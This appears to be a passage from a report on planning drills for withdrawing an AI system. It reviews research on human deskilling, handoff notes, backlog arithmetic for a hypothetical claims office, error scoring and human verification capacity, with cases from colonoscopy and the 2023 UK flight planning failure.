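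In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster at writing the programs.

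The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they take over faulty work. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

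This experiment measured know-how. The quiz tested what participants had learned about Trio, and a programmer could do badly on it while remembering exactly what their own program did. (Whether people lose skills they already had is a separate question, on which Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, collect evidence from several professions.)

In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions. Staff in a withdrawal drill may do the same, and the office would then record claims as continued by people even though a chatbot had read the file.

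*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether people can pick up an agent's work. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code and spent up to 20 minutes adding features without the agent.

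The agent group produced better pages at first but understood them much less well (d above 0.80). They were not much better at adding features, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had written the code themselves did better at extending it. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored higher than those who accepted them automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. The students had the chatbot during the second task, so it did not fully test how well they could work without AI. Programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) also said that they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they worked with AI.

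*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found a more reassuring result in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, either with or without an AI assistant. Others, who had not seen the code, then extended it without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI.

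These findings are compatible, since code written with AI help may be no harder for a stranger to pick up, while the person who supervised the writing loses much of the head start that authors normally have. If that is right, an office should plan as though all its staff were new to the open cases, including those who approved the AI system's decisions. But the evidence for newcomers is weaker than it looks, because Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A person still directed the work, and probably left more sensible traces than an agent working alone would.

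### What to leave for a successor

If staff are unfamiliar with the work, the notes they inherit matter a great deal. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this effect using AI coding agents. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 software tasks and had another agent take over from the same files. The second agent received the files alone, the files with a full log of the first agent's work, or the files with one of two kinds of short note. Because the files were the same, any difference in effort came from the information handed over.

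With the log or notes, successors needed 20% to 59% fewer steps at the median, but their results improved less. On work the first agent had left unfinished, successors completed 14% to 24% of tasks with files alone, depending on the model, and only 24% to 28% even with the most helpful kind of handover. Successors with files alone needed the most steps when the first agent had failed a test and begun a repair, because the files didn't show what it had already tried.

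The successors were AI models, so none of these percentages applies to people. The full log saved the most steps, but it added about 80,000 characters to the successor's initial reading. A model can take that in at once, but a claims handler might need an hour to read it for a single case. The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, so they are almost certainly the better choice for people. The structured version of the notes had sensible fields: what the agent changed, what evidence it had, what remained uncertain, what would be risky to undo and what to check next. A claims office would want to add a field for what the system had promised the claimant.

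The method would work well in an office. Organisers could give handlers two sets of similar claims, one with notes and one without, and compare the reconstruction times to see how much time the missing reasons add. They could also score separately whether handlers find the relevant evidence and whether they then finish the claim correctly, as *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does for AI models.

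Some managers will prefer to have a second AI system explain the files. In a drill, this substitute would be doing part of the judging, and it might not help much anyway. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance made no significant difference to how accurately people answered questions about a piece of code.

### When the AI system was faulty

The discussion so far has assumed that the records are incomplete but trustworthy. If an organisation withdraws an AI system because it was making mistakes, its recent records may be wrong, and a clear, well-organised note may only make a wrong conclusion more persuasive. The usable recovery point then moves back to the last state that somebody checked independently of the system.

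If the hypothetical office withdraws its system because the fraud scores have become unreliable, and an auditor last checked them two weeks earlier, the last usable record is 14 days old instead of seven hours old. Besides the 300 open claims, any of the about 14,000 claims the system has decided since the audit may need to be reviewed again.

Staff can keep the invoices and photographs that claimants sent in during those two weeks, since the fault didn't affect them, and redo only what the system inferred. To do this, they need records that show which entries came from the system. Frimpong warns that organisations often store AI outputs in their databases as established facts, which continue to influence decisions after the system has gone. If engineers can show that the fault began with an update last Wednesday, the recovery point can move forward to Wednesday, provided that their evidence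 doesn't come from the faulty system.

The period in doubt can span years. Frimpong describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. An official taking over those files in 2019 would have had to treat every flag, going back to 2013 if necessary, as unverified unless someone had checked it independently of the system.

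A fault in the old software would also have made it much harder for AccComp to recover. Its accountants relearned the work partly by studying the software's results, which were correct. If the results had been wrong, the accountants would have learned the software's mistakes.

In this kind of withdrawal, independent checks serve the purpose that backups serve in an ordinary outage, and their frequency limits how recent the recovery point can be. The checks must also be able to catch the fault in question. An auditor who confirms that payments match decisions has not tested whether the decisions were right. An office that properly checks its AI system's judgments every two weeks may have to go back two weeks, however often it backs up its files.

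## How fast the backlog grows and how long it takes to clear

New claims keep arriving while staff hunt for passwords and puzzle over old files. In the hypothetical claims office, 1,000 arrive each day, and every one that nobody decides correctly joins the *backlog*. Two short formulas cover how fast it grows and how long it takes to clear:

```
growth per day  =  A − C
days to clear   =  B / (K − A),   if K is greater than A

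A = arrivals per day
C = correct completions per day during the withdrawal
B = backlog when clearing begins
K = correct completions per day once clearing begins
```

K − A is spare capacity, the work an office can do beyond keeping up with new arrivals. An office with no spare capacity will never clear its backlog, however small.

### Counting only correct work

The formulas count correct completions because wrong decisions come back. Singh and colleagues offer a useful measure for this in their model of how firms keep human skill in reserve. *Effective throughput* is the share of a standard task load that a worker or an AI system completes correctly in a given period. A slow worker and a careless one can have the same effective throughput, since both leave part of the load undone. Suppose the standard load in the hypothetical office is 1,000 claims a day, and handlers decide 400 but have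 to redo 6% of them. They complete 376 correctly, so their effective throughput is 0.376. (Measuring that 6% is a problem of its own.)

The model puts the worker and the AI system on the same scale, so the loss when the system stops is the gap between them. But the model is theoretical and has no queue, so it leaves out the way unfinished work in a claims office carries over from one period to the next.

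The table follows the hypothetical office through its five-day drill. It leaves out the few claims that handlers decide on Tuesday.

| End of | Claims decided | Backlog, counting every decision | Backlog, counting only correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wednesday | 400 | 2,600 | 2,624 |
| Thursday | 400 | 3,200 | 3,248 |
| Friday | 400 | 3,800 | 3,872 |

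The AI system returns at 09:00 on Saturday. Suppose it can decide 1,500 claims a day but normally receives only 1,000. With spare capacity of 500 a day, it would clear a backlog of 3,800 claims in 7.6 days, or 3,872 in about 7.7. The office would therefore have a backlog for nearly 13 days in total, including the five-day withdrawal.

Adding spare capacity would shorten that period more than a faster start would. If people had reached steady output a day sooner, they would have decided another 376 claims correctly and shortened clearing by three quarters of a day. If the handlers instead kept working alongside the AI system after its return, spare capacity would rise to 876 claims a day and the backlog would clear in 4.4 days. If the system could process only 1,100 claims a day and the handlers didn't help, clearing would take 39 days.

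The backlog includes only claims that arrived after the withdrawal. Adding the 300 that were already open on Monday would extend the clearing time to 8.3 days. If the office had withdrawn the system because of a fault and had to review the roughly 14,000 claims decided since the last audit again, that would take another 28 days at the same spare capacity.

### If the AI system never returns

Without the AI system, the backlog in the hypothetical office grows by 624 claims a day while 1,000 arrive and people complete 376 correctly. To stop the growth, the office would need about 2.7 times its current human output. To also clear the existing 3,872 claims within 30 days, it would need three times its current human output. If output didn't rise, the backlog would shrink only if arrivals fell below 376 a day.

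Raw output is most misleading when capacity and arrivals are close. Suppose the office cuts arrivals to 380 a day. The backlog would grow by four claims a day and never clear, but managers who counted all 400 daily decisions would see a spare capacity of 20 and expect to clear 3,800 claims in 190 days. They might not find out for months, because many wrong decisions would come back only when claimants complained.

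Rehiring the people who did the work before may not be enough to stop the backlog growing, because AI can raise demand beyond anything people ever handled. Suppose the hypothetical office received 600 claims a day before it had an AI system, and employed just enough people to decide them. Once decisions took seconds, customers began to claim for small losses that had not been worth a three-week wait, and used their own AI tools to fill in the forms. Claims rose to 1,000 a day. If the office rehired its entire old team, with their skills intact, the backlog would still grow by 400 claims a day.

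Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed the same change in habits on a small scale in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a diary study that asked ten frequent users of language models to go without them for four working days. One graduate student used to wonder why anyone would ask a model trivial questions, but no longer saw any line between what people could and couldn't ask.

Some of the extra demand may disappear when the AI system stops. If the system sends letters that prompt replies, for example, fewer replies will arrive. Other demand may rise, as worried claimants phone to ask what has happened or submit the same claim twice. Organisers should therefore count arrivals on every day of a drill and compare them with the largest load the office's staff have handled without AI.

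### An air traffic backlog

When a British flight planning system failed on 28 August 2023, people took over a load far beyond their capacity. The system was conventional software, not AI. At 08:32 it received a flight plan it could not process, and within 20 seconds both the main system and its backup had shut themselves down. People immediately began entering flight plans by hand.

Staff could not enter flight plans by hand fast enough to keep up. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software typically processed about 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. At those rates, nearly 4,400 plans would have piled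 up by the time automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

NATS, the company that runs the service, prevented this by limiting flights to 360 an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, as the information already in the system went out of date. Staff spent their limited time mainly on updating the details of aircraft already in the air, and they exempted some priority flights from the limits. The review found no reports of safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

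Rationing moved the queue to the airports. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, about three and a half hours after the software came back. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. NATS reported in its own investigation that about 75% of planned flights operated that day, but that the passenger backlog lasted for the rest of the week.

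A lack of spare capacity explains most of the difference. Few planes had empty seats because it was the late-August bank holiday, one of the busiest days of the year. One stranded passenger followed an airline's booking link and found no flights for the next four or five days. An evaluator who measured only the queue of flight plans would have recorded a recovery within ten hours and missed nearly all the harm. Organisers of a withdrawal drill should ask who depends on the output and measure how long those people wait.

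One remedy is surge staff, extra people an organisation can call on when the system stops. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take a round-the-clock roster of about 200 more people during the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected so many manual entries to produce more errors. The review panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified the roster.

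The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, about what the extra roster would cost over seven to nine years. The software had been in service for about five years when it failed, so the roster would have cost less over that time than the failure did. However, the extra staff would not have prevented the whole loss. NATS also pointed out that airlines change more flight plans during a disruption, as they look for ways around it, so the staff would have had more work than on a normal day.

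A claims office has cheaper options, because its work can wait longer and many of its employees could learn to decide simple claims as surge staff. But surge staff add capacity only if they can get access and do the work correctly. Experienced handlers also have to spend time training them and checking their decisions. An office that plans to use surge staff should call in at least some during a drill and measure the rise in correct completions.

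### Queues after the system returns

Microsoft's business email service failed for about 24 hours between 11 and 13 November 2026 (reports differ on the exact dates). *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) relays an internal memo that describes the outage as the worst incident for customers in the service's history. The outage was not an AI withdrawal. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI did not cause the outage, although its Copilot assistant was also interrupted.

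It is still a useful example of queued work. Mail servers normally hold messages they can't deliver and try again later, so much of the mail would have arrived once the service recovered. The customers' own backlog would have begun then, with a day's delayed messages for their staff to read on top of the new ones.

Hospitals face a similar problem when their electronic record systems go down. Staff write notes and orders on paper and report urgent results by phone, and later someone has to enter the paper records into the system while new patients arrive. The hypothetical office would have 1,200 human decisions to record before its AI system could safely resume. At five minutes each, this would take 100 hours of staff time, which the count of undecided claims leaves out.

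### Which cases wait

Two offices with the same backlog can leave people waiting for very different lengths of time, depending on the order in which they decide claims. If the hypothetical office decides claims in order of arrival and the AI system does the same after it returns, nobody waits longer than about 3.8 days. If both always take the newest claim first, the first claim from Monday morning waits 12.6 days. Both figures ignore errors. Staff may start taking the newest claims first without meaning to, by working from the top of an inbox or helping whoever phoned that morning. The log should therefore give the age of the oldest undecided case as well as the size of the backlog.

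Even the age of the oldest case can be a poor guide when some claims are much more urgent than others. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day come from people whose homes are unfit to live in, and the office must decide these within two days. By the end of Friday, 100 such claims have arrived.

If handlers take every claim in order of arrival, nearly all 100 urgent claims miss the two-day limit. If they start taking urgent claims first at 09:00 on Wednesday, they can decide the 40 already waiting in less than an hour, and nearly all 100 meet the limit. The total backlog on Friday evening is 3,800 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the people still waiting have lost a suitcase or have nowhere to sleep.

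The total size of the backlog is most likely to hide serious harm when few cases are urgent but even a short delay in handling them causes irreversible damage. For this kind of work, the log should group the backlog by urgency and record the age of the oldest case and the number of overdue cases in each group. Staff can still handle the cases within each group in order of arrival.

Triage itself takes staff time, especially if the AI system used to do the sorting. In the hypothetical office, 2,000 claims are waiting on Wednesday morning. Reading each one for two minutes to judge its urgency would take 67 hours, more than eight people could do in a day. A question on the claim form about whether the claimant can still live at home would eliminate most of this work, but the office would have to add it before the withdrawal.

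Rationing can also protect urgent cases. The office might stop accepting claims below £100 for a week, or pay them without a full check and accept some losses. Either choice reduces the backlog without the office properly deciding more claims, so the log should list separately the claims that the office refused, postponed or paid without a full check. Otherwise, an office could keep its backlog under any ceiling by turning people away.

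### What happened when people lost AI tools

The best-known natural experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban on 1 April 2023 and lifted it late that month. Economists used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare the public activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in neighbouring countries.

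An early paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases (the finished versions of software that developers publish) by users who listed an employer or another organisation. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall for this group as a whole.

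Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it began, and finds no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. However, the chance that a user closed an issue (a reported bug or a request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, a drop of nearly a third in the activity closest to clearing a backlog. Less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time to its mistakes.

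A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that novices had gained the most from having it. The two teams disagree about novices, and the conflict is hard to resolve because they used different measures, comparison countries and periods. The longer period is more relevant to planning for a withdrawal, because a four-day window captures little beyond the initial disruption.

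Even a 6.4% fall is much smaller than the 60% drop in the hypothetical office. These developers had lost an early AI assistant for work they already did themselves. Many could also get around the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in the use of tools for doing so. Other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, remained available. The figures probably understate the effect that losing all AI tools would have had at the time, and they don't measure what happens when people lose an AI system that has been running a whole function.

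The ban also affected finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. Counting forecasts would have missed the loss of accuracy, which is the reason to use effective throughput.

Some missed work never joins a backlog. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses evidence from ChatGPT outages. Its main result, as reported in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, is that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. An investor who misses the moment for a trade may have no reason to make it later, so the trade can be lost without adding to the backlog.

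The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 caused much less disruption, because most of its users switched to another model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. During the suspension, about three quarters of the first group's proposed code changes named Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The developers submitted about five changes a day before, during and after the suspension.

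The study measured substitution rather than unaided work, but it shows why counting finished items is a weak measure. In a sample of 2,019 changes, Hua found that the developers who wrote the changes had merged 95% of them into the project themselves, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, but is little evidence that it was correct.

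The diary study by Oh and colleagues was tiny and did not measure output, but its participants tried to work without any language model for four days. They often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some worked overtime, and others put tasks off until afterwards. One gave up on organising information that a model would usually have handled, and another stopped polishing emails in English. The study may have missed the hardest work, since one student said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

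An ordinary count of the backlog would include only postponed tasks, missing those that were abandoned and treating hurried ones as finished. Before a drill, organisers could list the work they expect each day, including routine jobs that nobody formally requests, such as checking old claims for duplicate payments. At the end, they can mark each item as done, done to a lower standard, waiting or dropped. If staff stopped checking for duplicates on Monday, the result should include that even if no claimant notices.

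## How many errors people make and how much quality is lost

To count only correct work, someone has to find the wrong decisions. In the hypothetical claims office, people decide about 1,200 claims between Wednesday and Friday. Reviewers draw 200 of these at random and find errors in 12, or 6%. The earlier figure of 376 correct decisions a day is based on that review.

Before the AI system arrived, staff in the hypothetical office made errors in 4% of decisions. The AI system makes them in 2%. People in the drill therefore make three times as many errors as the system they replaced, and half as many again as staff used to make. The first gap is the quality that claimants lose during the withdrawal. The second may mean that staff have lost skill, although the claims may also have become harder. (Which gap matters for a pass is a separate choice, and a sample of 200 leaves both uncertain.)

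Comparing the number of people affected can give quite a different picture from comparing error rates. The handlers make 400 decisions a day and get 24 wrong (6%), while the AI system makes 1,000 and gets 20 wrong (2%). The handlers' error rate is three times as high, but they make only four more errors a day.

### Scoring the decisions

The organisers should write down what counts as an error before the drill starts. The hypothetical office might call a decision wrong if it refuses a valid claim, pays an invalid one, or gets the amount wrong by more than £20. The organisers would also have to settle awkward cases, such as a handler who reaches the right answer for a bad reason, or who asks for a document that the claimant has already sent. If they leave these until the results are in, they will be tempted to settle them in favour of the result they want.

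Reviewers should not know whether a person or the AI system made a decision, because reviewers who expect rusty handlers will look harder for their mistakes. Removing names may not be enough, since the AI system's letters are probably easy to recognise. It is safer for reviewers to decide each claim from the original documents before they see the decision they are scoring. Two reviewers should do this separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the log should record how often the first two disagreed. If they disagree about one claim in ten, a gap of two percentage points between handlers and the AI system could easily come from inconsistent reviewing.

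The files should include some of the AI system's decisions from before the drill and, if the office still has them, some that staff made before the AI system arrived. Otherwise the 4% may come from an old audit that used a different definition of error.

Reviewers must not treat the AI system's answer as the correct one, because they would then count every human disagreement with it as a mistake, even where the AI system was wrong. They also need to have learned the work independently. At AccComp, the accounting firm, a reviewer from the same team would have approved the faulty accounts.

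A plain count treats all errors alike. Suppose 11 of the 12 human errors in the hypothetical office are small overpayments, and one is a wrongful refusal to pay a family whose home has flooded. In 200 of the AI system's decisions, reviewers find two small overpayments and two such refusals. If a wrongful refusal counts as 20 small errors, the people score 31 and the AI system scores 42, so the AI system has done more harm with a third as many errors. If a refusal counts as only five, the scores are 16 and 12, and the AI system has done less harm. The scores are equal at a weight of nine. Because the weight can decide the result, the organisers should set it in advance and report the number of errors of each kind beside the weighted total.

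Some errors surface only when a claimant appeals or an auditor reopens the file. Reviewers could check the same 200 decisions again after three months and after a year. If three more errors have surfaced by then, the error rate rises from 6% to 7.5%. The AI system's decisions need the same length of follow-up, because errors in older decisions have had more time to surface.

### Speed and accuracy

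People can usually work faster if they accept more mistakes. An organisation that reports only speed or only accuracy can therefore improve its result without getting better at the work. The table shows three paces at which handlers in the hypothetical office might work.

| Pace | Decisions a day | Error rate | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 300 | 2% | 294 | 6 |
| As in the drill | 400 | 6% | 376 | 24 |
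| Hurried | 500 | 15% | 425 | 75 |

The careful handlers are as accurate as the AI system, but they miss the minimum of 400 decisions a day. The hurried ones pass easily if nobody checks their work. Effective throughput, which counts only correct decisions, is also higher at the hurried pace, because a wrong decision lowers it no more than an undecided claim does. Compared with the drill, the hurried pace adds 49 correct decisions a day and 51 wrong ones. The extra correct decisions don't justify the extra errors if people whose claims are wrongly refused give up, since people still in the queue will eventually get an answer.

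The log should record the volume, error rate and time per decision for the same people over the same hours. It should also record what the organisers told staff about pace, because handlers who believe the drill tests accuracy will slow down.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a North American hospital system for a year after it began using AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. They worked with 42 staff through interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. By the ninth month, however, at least three dosimetrists (the specialists who design the plans) said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

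During one workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They completed it, but it took longer than it used to and they were uncomfortable doing it. They would have passed a drill that scored only completion. The exercise was informal, and the researchers didn't report times or score the plans, so it doesn't show whether quality had fallen too.

Most of the study's evidence of lost skill is self-reported, but the researchers observed one change directly. A dosimetrist who would normally have drafted three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. The finished plans stayed within acceptable limits, so counting errors would not have revealed the change.

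### When the job is to check other work

An error rate is a poor measure for checking work, such as reviewing changes to software or looking for fraud. If two items in every hundred are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is wrong only 2% of the time. Counting only the faults caught doesn't work either, because a reviewer could catch them all by rejecting everything. A fair score has to count both missed faults and false alarms.

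Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe how an organisation could do this when an AI system normally helps with the checking. The test has five steps:

1. Specify the kind of error that people must catch, how soon they must catch it, and what information they will still have when the AI checker is off.
2. Collect cases that the staff haven't seen and whose correct answers are known. Independent experts can judge real cases. If real errors are too rare, the organisers can plant known errors in work that somebody has already verified.
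3. Have staff check the cases without the AI checker. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases that they flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that they flag.
4. Combine the two rates into the *sensitivity index*, d′ (pronounced "d prime").
5. Test the same people on new cases with the AI checker on, and score the checker's own output on those cases as well.

The formula for the fourth step is:

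```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
```

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Five per cent of it lies below −1.645, so z(5%) is −1.645. Staff who catch 50% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore have a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90% with the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of about 2.93, because z(90%) is 1.282 and 1.282 + 1.645 is about 2.93.

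That improvement is larger than it may look. In Gan and Gan's model, independent evidence adds up in units of d′ squared, so reaching 2.926 would take about 3.4 times as much specialist skill as those staff have. A short refresher course is unlikely to provide that much.

Staff can also catch more faults without becoming any better at telling good work from bad. If the same people flag anything slightly suspicious, they might catch 78.9% of faults with a 20% false-alarm rate, but their d′ is still 1.645. In a batch of 400 items with 20 faults, the stricter approach catches about six more faults but raises 57 more false alarms. This may be sensible during a withdrawal, when a missed fault has serious consequences and somebody has time for the extra checks, but readers given only the hit rate would mistake it for greater skill.

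The fifth step shows how much the AI checker contributes. In Gan and Gan's example, the same staff catch 91.1% of faults with the checker on, again with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.993. Squaring the two values and subtracting gives 8.96 − 2.71, or about 6.25, as the checker's contribution. The checker's own d′ squared should also be 6.25 if people make full use of it and its evidence doesn't overlap with theirs. If the checker scores higher than that alone, either the two overlap or people are using it badly, for instance by deferring to it when they should trust their own judgment. (A checker that gives only a pass or a fail will also produce some shortfall, because it withholds detail.)

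The test measures only how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If half the cases are faulty, people may also be more alert than they are in ordinary work. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for sound and faulty cases, and Gan and Gan recommend a different index when the results contradict this. Because d′ doesn't account for time, a reviewer who spends an hour on each case could score very well, so the log should include time per case here too.

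### A better checker and a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan also used their model to simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their AI checker is. Each decides how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from errors that get through. The table gives the share of errors that each checker catches, and all three have a false-alarm rate of 5%. All these figures are simulated, and nobody has measured them in a real workplace.

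| AI checker | While it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker gives the best results while it works and by far the worst when it first fails. It leaves so few errors for people to catch that the organisation gains less from their skill and stops paying for routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff do little better than people with no specialist training, who would catch 12.6% of errors. The organisation with the weakest checker has kept all its routine practice and loses much less when its checker fails.

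The strongest checker still gives the best results over a long run that includes periods when the checker works and periods when it fails. An organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one using the weakest. The fall in performance also depends on the model's assumption that organisations let practice lapse when it is no longer worthwhile. An organisation that kept its staff in practice anyway would avoid much of the fall.

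The simulation gives a good reason to test people without the checker, since the organisation with the best everyday results performs worst without it. It also suggests testing them at the start of a withdrawal. The simulated organisations start rebuilding their skills immediately, and the gap between those with the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks from 53.5 percentage points to about six after ten periods. If staff in a real drill also improve with practice, a test on the last day would miss their weakest performance.

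### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

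*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off according to the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the tool arrived and three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

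The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

With the tool on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared its doctors with and without AI in early 2022 would have found a gap of 2.9 points, less than half the fall since the previous autumn. The hypothetical office would have the same problem if it had no record of its 4% error rate from before the AI system.

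The most serious objection concerns workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time could make a significant difference.

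The patients also differed between the two groups. The second group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The researchers adjusted for both, though Zhou expects that some differences remain. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, so researchers can't use the detection rate to separate the doctors' performance from their patients' health. Planting errors, as in Gan and Gan, would solve this problem for office work, but it isn't possible with adenomas.

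It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or tried less hard when the tool was off. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Patients examined without AI are equally badly off in either case, but the hospital needs to know the cause, because practice that may restore a lost skill may not help a doctor who has stopped concentrating.

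Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably takes over one part. They recommend that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI, which is a good rule for any organisation that wants to be able to withdraw a system. Three of the study's authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

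Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not fall over time. However, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

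An exchange of letters about the Japanese data shows why severity matters. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that AI would make little difference to detecting growths this large, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. That seems plausible, but the overall detection rate would not have shown this difference. The team adds that the ultimate measure is whether patients go on to develop cancer, which will take much longer to find out.

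The study most like a withdrawal drill is a Norwegian one, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate did not change significantly, going from 28.3% to 27.2%.

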